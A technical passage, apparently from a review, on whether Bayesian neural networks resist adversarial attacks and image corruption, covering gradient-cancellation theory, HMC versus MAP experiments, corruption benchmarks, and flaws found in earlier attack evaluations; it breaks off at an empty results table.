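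When the data lie in a linear subspace, a symmetry argument gives the same result without infinite width. Let $u$ be a unit vector orthogonal to the subspace, and replace the first-layer weight matrix $W$ with $W(I-2uu^\top)$. This reverses the sign of every hidden unit's response to $u$ and leaves its response to directions perpendicular to $u$ unchanged. The network's outputs on the subspace, and therefore the likelihood, stay the same. If the prior gives all first-layer weights the same variance, the prior density is also unchanged. The posterior then assigns equal probability to any set of weight settings and its mirror image, a symmetry the 2020 argument lacked. The reflection reverses the sign of the orthogonal gradients of the logits, the probabilities and the loss, so their exact posterior means are zero at any network width.

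### Curved data and unequal pixels

Real images lie close to a small linear subspace, but not exactly in one. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 153 directions capture 95% of the variance of MNIST, and 216 do so for CIFAR-10. The other 631 directions of MNIST share the remaining 5%. The proof applies exactly only where the data do not vary at all, as at a pixel that is blank in every image.

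Bortolussi and colleagues also expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds, because with many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a smooth manifold is almost flat over a short distance. This is plausible for kernels that fade with distance, but it can fail for ReLU networks. Without bias terms, a ReLU network's output doubles when its input doubles. If the data lie on a circle around the origin, the outward direction is orthogonal to the circle, and the derivative in that direction is the output divided by the radius. Sampled networks that agree on the circle must therefore also agree on this derivative, so averaging any number of them does not cancel it.

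Cancellation also requires the prior to treat all input directions alike. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their result extends to convolutional networks, whose kernels may weight the products of different pixels unequally. A two-pixel example shows that unequal weights can prevent cancellation. Let the data lie on the line $x_1=x_2$ and let the kernel depend on $2x_1x_1'+x_2x_2'$. The derivative of this expression with respect to $x$ along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ is $(2x_1'-x_2')/\sqrt2$. When $x'$ is on the line, this equals $x_1'/\sqrt2$, which is zero only at the origin.

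### Variance and finite steps

As Bortolussi and colleagues stress, individual samples have nonzero orthogonal gradients even where the mean orthogonal gradient is zero. In the subspace case, the calculation above also shows that the orthogonal derivative has zero covariance with every training target. The data therefore contain no information about it, and its posterior is the same as its prior.

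With the kernel $K(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2h^2}$, where the length $h$ sets how quickly the functions vary, the derivative in each orthogonal direction has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/h$, both before and after training. With 600 orthogonal directions, the orthogonal gradient of one sampled function has a typical length of $24.5/h$. Averaging 100 independent samples reduces this to about $2.4/h$. A deployed predictor that keeps those 100 samples still has an orthogonal gradient, and an attacker who knows the samples can follow it.

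A zero derivative at the image is also weak evidence about the output some distance away. Suppose two sampled networks for a two-class problem have logits of $2+10t-100t^2$ and $2-10t-100t^2$ for the correct class against the other, where $t$ is the distance moved in an orthogonal direction. At $t=0$ their gradients are 10 and −10, so their average, $2-100t^2$, has a gradient of zero.

| Distance $t$ | First network's probability | Second network's probability | Averaged prediction |
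|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The averaged prediction changes label before $t$ reaches 0.2. FGSM finds no slope in this direction at the image, but PGD can find one if it starts from a random nearby point.

Some kernels do protect against finite steps. With the kernel $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2h^2}$ and data in a subspace, a step of length $t$ orthogonal to the subspace multiplies the posterior mean by $e^{-t^2/2h^2}$. If the two classes are coded as +1 and −1 and the predicted label is the sign of the mean, such a step can shrink the mean but never change the label. This protection depends on the kernel's shape over the whole step, and a zero derivative at the starting point would not be enough.

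### The same gradient without averaging

Kernel ridge regression chooses one function that fits the targets while keeping a measure of its complexity small. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^N\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\sigma^2\lVert f\rVert_K^2$$

where the norm $\lVert f\rVert_K$ is large for functions that are irregular by the standard of the kernel. The minimiser has the form $\sum_i\alpha_iK(x,x_i)$. Substituting this form gives

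$$\lVert y-K_{XX}\alpha\rVert^2+\sigma^2\alpha^\top K_{XX}\alpha$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha=(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y$. These are the coefficients of the Gaussian process mean.

The averaged prediction of Gaussian process regression is therefore identical to a point estimate with the same kernel. Their outputs match at every input, so they have the same gradients and respond identically to every perturbation. The vanishing orthogonal gradient is not evidence that averaging makes a regression model more robust than this point estimate. In the subspace case, the orthogonal gradient also vanishes without averaging in a finite-width MAP network, because the weight penalty removes first-layer weights that respond only to orthogonal directions.

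A network trained by gradient descent without a prior is a different matter. Melamed and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks on two-class data in a linear subspace, training only the first layer. Each update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it lies within the subspace. The orthogonal part of the weights stays at its random starting value throughout training. They proved that, with high probability when there are many orthogonal dimensions, the orthogonal gradient of the output has a length of at least

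$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,r}{2}}$$

where $a$ is the share of hidden units active at the input and $r$ is the share of dimensions orthogonal to the data. If half the units are active and 631 of 784 dimensions are orthogonal, the bound is 0.45. They also showed that smaller starting weights or an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights can make the network more robust in these directions. A Bayesian network could thus beat this baseline entirely because of its prior.

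Averaging over random starting points can also cancel gradients, even without a posterior. If the first-layer starting weights are Gaussian with equal variances, every starting point is as probable as its mirror image. Gradient descent on data in the subspace preserves this symmetry, so the mean orthogonal gradient of a deep ensemble tends to zero as the ensemble grows. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that bootstrapping, which trains each member on a resampled dataset, would be ineffective because it varies the networks along the manifold. That is right if all the members start from the same weights, but different random starts also vary them in orthogonal directions. Deep ensembles did not improve robustness in the experiments in Carbone's thesis. Gradients would cancel only partly in a small ensemble, so this result does not rule out some reduction in the gradient.

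Carbone also argues that cancellation depends on a posterior with several peaks, and shows projections of HMC weight samples that fall into separate clusters. If the posterior narrowed to a single point as data accumulated, the Bayesian network would be exactly as robust as the corresponding point-estimate network. But a single broad peak can be enough for cancellation, as in the subspace case, where the orthogonal part of the first-layer weights keeps its Gaussian prior, which has one peak at zero.

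### The experiment on a line

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theory on a regression task with a known data manifold. The data lay on the line $x_1=x_2$ in a two-dimensional input space, and the correct output was $0.2x_1^2-x_1$. They trained networks with one hidden layer by HMC and by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from part of the data. At 70 points on the line, they measured how fast the output changed across the line (orthogonal) and along it (parallel). For the Bayesian networks, they used the posterior mean of the gradient. In the table, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise assumed in the targets.

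| Training | Hidden units | Average orthogonal gradient | Largest orthogonal gradient | Average parallel gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, $\sigma=0.4$ | 16 | 0.0556 | 0.1116 | 1.1961 |
| HMC, $\sigma=0.4$ | 64 | 0.0613 | 0.0836 | 1.2028 |
| HMC, $\sigma=0.4$ | 512 | 0.0132 | 0.0355 | 1.1991 |
| HMC, $\sigma=0.1$ | 16 | 0.1127 | 0.1921 | 1.3214 |
| HMC, $\sigma=0.1$ | 64 | 0.0539 | 0.1271 | 1.3171 |
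| HMC, $\sigma=0.1$ | 512 | 0.0479 | 0.0900 | 1.3251 |
| Gradient descent | 16 | 0.4337 | 0.8056 | 1.5525 |
| Gradient descent | 64 | 0.2612 | 0.6676 | 1.5435 |
| Gradient descent | 512 | 0.1234 | 0.2491 | 1.5262 |

With 512 hidden units, the average orthogonal gradient was about nine times as large for gradient descent as for HMC with $\sigma=0.4$, but only 2.6 times as large as for HMC with $\sigma=0.1$. The average parallel gradient stayed above 1 in every network. Averaging accurate networks cannot remove this sensitivity, because the task requires the output to change along the line. In a digit classifier, moving along the line would correspond to turning one realistic digit into another.

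Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the decline with width to the network approaching the infinite-width limit. But if the prior gives both inputs' weights the same variance, the exact posterior mean of the gradient across the line is zero even with 16 units. The nonzero HMC values would then come from imperfect sampling. Sampling error may also explain why the decline is uneven, with a slightly higher average at 64 units than at 16 when $\sigma=0.4$. Greater width also reduced the orthogonal gradient under gradient descent, which involves no averaging because it trains only one network.

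The baseline leaves the effect of the prior unresolved. Bortolussi and colleagues do not mention weight decay for any of their networks, and they list training settings for the image experiments but not for the line. Without weight decay, gradient descent does not remove the orthogonal gradient. The two inputs are always equal in the training data, so each step changes a hidden unit's two input weights by the same amount. The difference between those weights makes the output respond to movement across the line, and it keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it.

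The experiment includes one point estimate with the right prior, the posterior mean of the matching Gaussian process, which is also the kernel ridge solution. Bortolussi and colleagues plotted this mean but do not present it as a point estimate. Its orthogonal gradient was zero all along the line. Away from the line, the gradient was nonzero and depended heavily on $\sigma$, so even this idealised predictor responds to orthogonal changes once an input has left the manifold. A MAP network with 512 units and the same prior as the HMC network would show whether averaging contributed anything at finite width.

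### Gradient norms on images

For images, Bortolussi and colleagues reported heat maps of the loss gradient averaged over posterior samples, as Carbone and colleagues had done in 2020. The images come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the networks were trained with HMC or variational inference. Maps from a single sample show clear positive and negative patches, which fade as more samples are averaged. On 250 test images from each dataset, the norm of the mean gradient also fell as samples were added, again faster under HMC than under variational inference.

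Cancellation would produce this pattern, but so would shrinking sampling error. The plots include no MAP network to show how small the gradient would be without averaging. The theory predicts that averaging cancels only the part of the gradient orthogonal to the data manifold, but the plots combine it with the parallel part because nobody knows the exact manifold of handwritten digits. The parallel part of the loss gradient disappears only if the network fits the data almost perfectly, and these networks had a test accuracy of about 95% on MNIST and 89% to 92% on Fashion-MNIST.

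The HMC settings are another reason for doubt. On MNIST, each new sample followed 10 simulation steps of size 0.002. With the usual unit mass, a weight unconstrained by the data moves by roughly 0.02 between samples. If its prior standard deviation is 1, a random walk with moves of this size needs about 2,500 samples to travel one standard deviation, and the run produced 500. The chain is then unlikely to have visited mirror-image networks in equal proportion, so the symmetry behind the proof can hardly explain the small gradients.

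Feng and colleagues accept the theory in the infinite limit but do not think it explains the reported robustness. The exact zeros they found among the samples' gradients also shrink the mean, without any cancellation between opposite gradients.

Carbone and colleagues also used Half Moons, a dataset of two classes that form interlocking crescents in a plane. They trained HMC networks with 32 to 512 units per hidden layer on 5,000 to 15,000 points and kept those with a test accuracy above 80%. At 100 test points, the mean loss gradient shrank as the networks and training sets grew. But they plotted the derivatives with respect to the two coordinates, which do not separate movement along a crescent from movement across it. A better fit to the data would also shrink both derivatives, because a confident, correct prediction has a small loss gradient even in a single network.

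## Noise and corruption in directions the training data lack

In directions where the training images do not vary, the posterior over the weights is the same as the prior. The cancellation theory relies on the prior's symmetry, but the prior's width can make the network less robust. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that networks sampled from the posterior keep random weights in these directions, while a MAP network sets them to zero. Their predictions can match on clean images and differ greatly on noisy ones.

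### A pixel that is always black

Unit $j$ in the first hidden layer receives the input $a_j=\sum_iw_{ij}x_i+b_j$. Suppose pixel $i$ is zero in every training image, as the corner pixels are in MNIST. The weight $w_{ij}$ then always multiplies zero, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior makes $w_{ij}$ independent of the other weights $\theta_-$, the posterior factorises:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta_-)\,p(\theta_-)}{Z}\;p(w_{ij})$$

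In every posterior sample, $w_{ij}$ is a random draw from its prior, $\mathcal N(0,\gamma^2)$. The MAP network maximises the posterior, so it sets $w_{ij}$ to the prior's peak, which is zero. In training, weight decay moves the weight towards zero, and the data contribute no gradient to oppose it.

For example, suppose a two-class network has the logit $4-\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2)$, and a clean image gives $a_1=a_2=1$. The logit is then 2, and the correct class has a probability of 0.88. A pixel that is black in every training image feeds both hidden units, and both of its weights are zero in the MAP network. Four equally probable samples, one for each combination of +1 and −1, stand in for a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 on these two weights. All other weights keep their MAP values. The table shows the probability of the correct class as corruption brightens the pixel.

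| Pixel value | MAP | Both weights +1 | One +1, one −1 (two samples) | Both weights −1 | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

The averaged prediction changes label before the pixel reaches 4, while the MAP prediction does not change. The effects of several pixels accumulate, so sixteen always-black pixels that each rise to 1 typically shift a hidden unit as much as one that rises to 4.

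### Combinations of pixels that stay constant

The same argument covers any direction in which the training images do not vary. Let $u$ be a unit vector with $u^\top x_n=0$ for every training image. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal brightness, for instance, their difference is such a direction. Rotating the coordinates so that $u$ becomes an axis does not change a Gaussian prior with equal variances. The quantity $u^\top x$ then behaves like an always-black pixel whose weight into unit $j$ is $u^\top w_j$. A perturbation $tu$ shifts the unit's input by

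$$t\,u^\top w_j\sim\mathcal N(0,t^2\gamma^2)$$

across the posterior samples, and by zero in the MAP network.

If the combination has a constant nonzero value $k$, the data constrain only $kw+b$, where $w$ is the weight along $u$ and $b$ is the bias. The quantity $w-kb$ keeps its prior. The MAP solution then has $w=kb$, so it still responds somewhat to noise along $u$. Subtracting the mean training image from every input makes $k$ zero and removes this response.

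A convolutional layer applies the same small filter all over the image, so always-black corners don't leave any filter weight unconstrained. The training data leave the filter partly unconstrained only if some combination of pixels is constant across all the patches it covers.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the mechanism on MNIST using principal components, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Along the low-variance components, the first-layer weights sampled by HMC were spread almost exactly as in the prior, and the MAP weights were close to zero. When the researchers added Gaussian noise along the 50 lowest-variance components, the MAP network was much more robust than the Bayesian network. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 highest-variance components. This is the best evidence for the mechanism, since a Bayesian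 network that was more fragile overall would have done worse in both tests.

Small training sets also leave directions unconstrained, because 50 images span at most 50 of the 784 pixel dimensions. After training on 50 MNIST images, HMC was 53.4% accurate and MAP was 66.4% accurate. With 100 images, HMC reached 65.4% and MAP 74.3%, and with 1,000 images, HMC reached 90.3% and MAP 90.2%.

More recent work supports the first step of the argument. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) shows that in a model linear in its weights, the posterior covariance equals the prior covariance along all weight directions that change no training prediction. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) finds that in networks with many more units than they need, the posterior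 of the weights also tends towards the prior. But the output can still be stable. In the paper's simplest example, the output is $x\sum_mw_{1,m}w_{2,m}$. If the data fix the sum, each weight can vary almost as widely as under the prior while the output stays the same for every $x$. Corruption does harm only when it activates weights that had no effect on the training images.

### A zero slope and a large response

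The averaged prediction can fail in this way even though its mean input gradient is zero. In the table's example, the four sampled logits have slopes of −2, 0, 0 and 2 when the pixel is black, so the mean slope is zero, as the cancellation theory predicts. For a small pixel value $t$, the first-order changes in probability cancel and the remaining drop grows roughly as $t^2$. The drop is 0.0008 at $t=0.1$ and 0.07 at $t=1$. The MAP network also has zero slope, but its output stays the same at every pixel value.

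Averaging over posterior samples doesn't fully cancel these shifts, because the softmax and ReLU are nonlinear. When a logit is already high, lowering it reduces the softmax probability more than raising it by the same amount increases it. A ReLU can turn shifts that average to zero into a positive mean shift. If a unit's input is zero on the clean image and noise adds a Gaussian shift with standard deviation $s$ across the posterior samples, the unit's mean output rises from zero to about $0.4s$. More samples don't remove this increase, and the later layers receive inputs unlike those they had in training.

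Neither effect occurs in Bayesian linear regression. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues note that a shift $v$ away from the data's subspace adds $w^\top v$ to the prediction. This term has mean zero and variance $\gamma^2\lVert v\rVert^2$, so the shift increases the uncertainty without changing the mean prediction.

Most of the corruptions in the tests below are much larger than the changes allowed in an adversarial attack, so a network that is inaccurate under noise may still be accurate within a small radius of the original input.

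### Accuracy on corrupted images

The problem first appeared in the HMC study by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted copies of the test images, using 16 corruption types at five intensities. They compared HMC with methods including stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to gradient steps to draw approximate posterior samples.

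| Method | Clean accuracy | Average corrupted accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| One network, gradient descent | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |

HMC had the highest accuracy on clean data and the lowest on corrupted data, although on average it was level with the single network. The single network was more accurate at high corruption intensities, with 69% under the strongest pixelation compared with 44% for HMC. The single network was trained with weight decay, but Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters separately for each method, so this comparison may not hold the prior fixed.

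The follow-up by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of averaging. On MNIST, their MAP networks used a weight decay of 100, which corresponds to the Gaussian prior variance of 1/100 in their Bayesian networks. Each Bayesian network averaged 90 HMC samples. The accuracies below are for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

| MNIST test images | MAP | Variational inference | HMC |
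|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Change of scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The largest gaps are for brightness and Gaussian noise, both of which alter pixels that were always black in the training data. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 on normalised pixels. With this prior, applying it to 100 always-black pixels would add noise with a standard deviation of $0.1\times3\times\sqrt{100}=3$ to a hidden unit's input. Increasing the number of HMC samples from 100 to 1,200 raised accuracy under brightness only from 22.3% to 23.4%, so too few samples cannot explain the poor results.

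Bayesian convolutional networks had similar trouble. Under brightness and fog corruptions, one with a heavier-tailed Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten MAP networks stayed above 90% accuracy. The Bayesian networks were most competitive on shifted, rotated, sheared and rescaled digits. Shifting a digit leaves its small patches almost unchanged, so it creates few patterns that were absent from the training data. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian convolutional networks beat the ensemble on clean images but did worse than even a single MAP network on all four kinds of noise at the second-highest intensity.

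Lowering the posterior's temperature is another way to test this mechanism. Raising the posterior density to the power $1/T$, with $T<1$, shrinks the variance of a weight the data don't constrain from $\gamma^2$ to $T\gamma^2$. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried this on MNIST with Gaussian noise. At a noise level of 3, the gradient-descent network was nearly 60% accurate and a single HMC sample about 20%, but at $T=10^{-3}$ HMC performed about as well as gradient descent. This fits the mechanism, though a low temperature narrows the posterior in every direction, including those the data constrain. In the follow-up, $T=10^{-2}$ helped with some kinds of noise but worsened performance on the brightness and stripe corruptions.

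Averaging over the posterior helped with another kind of shift. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trained convolutional networks on digits with ten added pixels that gave away the label, then tested them without this clue. HMC was 64.3% accurate, against 48.6% for MAP and 73.0% for a deep ensemble. The added pixels varied in the training data, so the networks could learn to rely on them, and setting unused weights to zero did not protect MAP.

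### Approximations that avoid the problem

Many methods that need less compute avoid most of the damage because they do not capture the posterior's width in unconstrained directions. A deep ensemble averages several approximate MAP networks, each of which is insensitive to those directions. Monte Carlo dropout randomly removes units from one such network, and the remaining units are also insensitive to them. SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights from late in gradient descent, after weight decay has shrunk the unused combinations. A last-layer Laplace approximation keeps the first layer at its MAP values.

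Variational inference with independent Gaussians is a partial exception. It can reproduce the prior exactly for the weight of an always-black pixel, so it has the same problem there. If two pixels are always equal, however, the data constrain only the sum of their weights. If the prior variance is 1 and the data add 99 to each entry of the two weights' precision matrix, the true posterior variance along the normalised difference is 1. The best pair of independent Gaussians has a variance of 0.01 in every direction, because it cannot be narrow for the sum and wide for the difference. This poor approximation reduces the harmful randomness, which may be why variational inference fell between MAP and HMC under Gaussian noise.

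SGLD's robustness is harder to explain. If run for long enough with small steps, SGLD should also draw the weights that the training data don't constrain from the prior, yet it had the best accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The SGLD variants whose predictions were closest to HMC's were less robust to corruption than the others.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also tested networks trained without a stated prior, whose unused weights keep their random starting values. These networks were competitive under corruption because common initialisation schemes start the weights near zero. Starting from larger weights reduced accuracy on most corruptions, so the point-estimate network's robustness in this comparison comes partly from the choice of starting weights.

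### Newer tests of approximate methods

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) compared nine approximate methods with MAP in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained two architectures to identify sleep stages from recordings of mice, then tested them on recordings from other laboratories, other genotypes and rats. Within each architecture, all methods used the same prior variance. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each sleep stage equal weight. MultiSWAG averages SWAG approximations from ten separately trained networks.

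| Method | Shifted data, U-Sleep | Shifted data, CNN-GRU |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Variational inference | 79.6 | 77.4 |
| SGLD | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.1 | 79.7 |
| MultiSWAG | 82.5 | 78.9 |

Most methods beat MAP, and their gains were larger than on unshifted data, where the largest was 2.2 points. But the MAP scores varied a good deal between training runs, with a 95% interval of ±4.4 points for U-Sleep, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Adjusting the MAP network's temperature barely improved its probabilities, which suggests the other methods' gains did not come from lower confidence alone.

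Image tests also favour ensembles. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that deep ensembles did better on CIFAR-100-C than Monte Carlo dropout and a new Laplace-type method at every severity, with a wider gap at the highest. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated a 2019 comparison of a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and closely reproduced the original results. These tests show that averaging, especially across separately trained networks, can help under corruption and natural shifts. They did not include HMC, so they don't show whether its failure extends to larger networks and other kinds of data.

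### Priors that depend on the training inputs

If the prior's width in unconstrained directions causes the failure, a narrower prior there should reduce it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior called EmpCov for each first-layer unit's weights:

$$w_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\;\beta\,\Sigma_x+\nu I)$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the training images, $\beta$ sets the overall scale and $\nu$ is a small positive constant. In a direction $u$ where the images do not vary, $\Sigma_xu=0$ and the prior variance is only $\nu$. The prior uses the images but not their labels. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the image patches.

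With EmpCov, the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 were competitive with deep ensembles, although the CIFAR-10 network still did worse than MAP when the corruption changed the contrast. EmpCov raised the accuracy of the convolutional network on MNIST from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, but did not significantly improve it under brightness or fog corruption.

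Brightness and fog raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights, so a second prior, SumFilter, favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. With this prior, the Bayesian network matched or beat MAP on all but two of the standard MNIST corruptions, but it did not improve under Gaussian noise. Each prior fixes a particular weakness, so choosing between them requires some idea of which corruption to expect.

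Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, left the prior alone and corrected the test images instead. Their method, ShiftMatch, gives a batch of corrupted images the same mean and covariance as the training images:

$$x\;\mapsto\;(x-\bar x_{\text{test}})\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{1/2}+\bar x_{\text{train}}$$

ShiftMatch also corrects the outputs of later layers. A direction with no variance in training has none after the correction, so the random weights again multiply a constant. Wang and Aitchison applied ShiftMatch to the HMC samples that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had published. At the highest CIFAR-10-C intensity, performance improved by 24.6% for HMC and 12.4% for deep ensembles, and corrected HMC beat uncorrected ensembles. HMC's larger gain is expected if unconstrained weights caused much of its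 failure. However, unlike the other methods, ShiftMatch needs a batch of test images with the same corruption. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) also uses the new inputs, through a prior that raises uncertainty on inputs far from the training data.

Random variation inside a network can help if the later layers learn to tolerate it. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added noise to a hidden layer of a Fashion-MNIST classifier and retrained the layers after it. When the noise had the same covariance as the changes that motion blur causes in that layer, accuracy under strong blur rose from 30% to 64%. Noise without this structure gave 29%. Bayesian averaging differs from this method because a Bayesian network's unconstrained weights have no effect on clean training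 images, so the later layers cannot learn to tolerate the random variation in those weights.

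## Attacks on averaged predictions

Random noise rarely points in the directions where a classifier is weakest, but an attacker who can sample from the posterior can search for them. In 2020, Carbone and colleagues reported that this search almost always failed against Bayesian networks. Later tests, which used a different gradient and probably a larger perturbation radius, found the opposite.

### One step against the average

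To take one PGD step, the attacker draws $S$ weight samples, runs the current image $x^{(t)}$ through each sampled network and averages the probabilities they give the correct class. The attacker then moves the image along the sign of the gradient of that average's loss:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\Big[-\log\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S p(y\mid x^{(t)},\theta_s)\Big]\Big)$$

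FGSM is a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Feng and colleagues used this form of attack, with 40 steps for PGD.

Carbone and colleagues attacked along the mean of the loss gradients of 10, 50 or 250 sampled networks, which raises the networks' average loss. That average is never smaller than the loss of the averaged prediction, so an attack can raise it without much changing that prediction, which is the model's actual output.

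| Effect on the ten samples | Average of the losses | Loss of the averaged prediction | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| One sample falls to $10^{-10}$ | 2.40 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| All ten fall to 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

An attack that maximizes the average loss selects the perturbation that makes one sampled network's prediction badly wrong, which leaves the predicted label correct. The other perturbation lowers the correct class's average probability to 0.4, so it changes the label if a single wrong class receives the remaining 0.6.

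### Too few weight samples

An attacker who uses only a few weight samples gets a noisy gradient. Däubener and Fischer worked out the consequences for a classifier whose outputs are linear in the input, when the attacker computes $\delta$ from one set of samples and the network classifies with another. Write $f_y-f_c$ for the margin between the correct class and a wrong class $c$ in the second set, and $\beta$ for the angle between $\delta$ and the direction that reduces this margin fastest. The label survives against class $c$ if $\beta$ is at least 90°, or if

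$$\frac{f_y-f_c}{\lVert\nabla_x(f_y-f_c)\rVert_2\,\cos\beta}>\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

At an angle of 60° the attacker needs a perturbation twice as long as the shortest one that would work.

We can estimate the angle from the gradient's mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over the posterior. If the network predicts with many samples, its own gradient is close to $\mu$, and an attacker who averages $S$ independent gradients typically has

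$$\cos\beta\approx\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert_2^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/S}}$$

For the two Fashion-MNIST networks whose gradients Däubener and Fischer measured, this gives the following values.

| Samples per attack step | Bayesian network | Infinite mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

With one sample, an $\ell_2$ step has about half of its maximum first-order effect against the Bayesian network and less than a fifth against the mixture. PGD recovers some of this loss by drawing new samples at every step, so errors in different steps partly cancel. Feng and colleagues used ten samples per step and saw no need for more.

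Feng and colleagues found two errors in the attack code that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 alongside a training penalty meant to make Bayesian networks more robust. The code computed its gradient from one randomly chosen network rather than from the averaged prediction. Its PGD step size was also thousands of times larger than the perturbation radius, which pushed each pixel to the edge of its allowed range at every step. After Feng and colleagues corrected the attack, robust accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 fell from 25.3% to 8.6% under FGSM and from 3.6% to 0.04% under PGD.

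### Overflow

When a network is so confident that the computer rounds its probability to 1, the computed loss gradient is exactly zero. FGSM then returns the original image, and the test counts the failed attack as a success for the network.

The networks of Carbone and colleagues had very large logits, so Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while constructing each perturbation. This reduces a gap of 300 between two logits to 3, so the gradient no longer vanishes. They then tested the perturbed images on the original network, without the division. The test is fair because an attacker may find $\delta$ by any method, and only the original network's response matters.

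Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) had already run into the same problem in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They built variational networks on the code of Carbone and colleagues and noticed that the softmax often saturated so completely that they could not compute gradients. They switched to a loss based on differences between logits, which bypasses the softmax.

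### The second softmax

Software packages for attacking ordinary networks usually expect logits and apply the softmax themselves as part of the loss. A Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax. If a researcher passes that output to a standard package, the package treats the probabilities $P_1,\dots,P_{10}$ as logits and computes

$$q_y=\frac{e^{P_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10}e^{P_j}}$$

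The largest possible value occurs when the network is certain of the correct class, so that $P_y=1$ and the other nine are 0:

$$q_y\le\frac{e}{e+9}=\frac{2.718}{11.718}=0.23$$

The smallest probability for the correct class is $1/(e+9)=0.085$, which occurs when the network is certain of a wrong class. The attack's loss therefore always lies between 1.46 and 2.46, while the correct loss ranges from zero to infinity.

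The cap looks drastic, but on its own it does little to FGSM. The gradient of the capped loss is

$$\sum_jq_j\nabla_xP_j-\nabla_xP_y$$

If only two classes are in contention, this gradient equals $-\nabla_xP_y$ times a factor between 0.85 and 1.15. The correct loss gradient, $-\nabla_xP_y/P_y$, points in the same direction. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so both gradients produce the same perturbation.

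The second softmax does more harm when the code averages the gradients of separate samples. It turns each sample's loss gradient into something close to a probability gradient, which is tiny when the sample is confident, whether it is right or wrong. Only undecided samples contribute, and there are few of them when the posterior's samples have enormous logits. Combined with overflow, this can leave an attack with no direction to follow. Feng and colleagues corrected the gradient, the logit scale and the softmax together, so their results do not show how much each error contributed.

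### The claim of 97%

Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 test images per dataset at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, using 250 posterior samples for each gradient. PGD took 15 steps. For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random.

| Data and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
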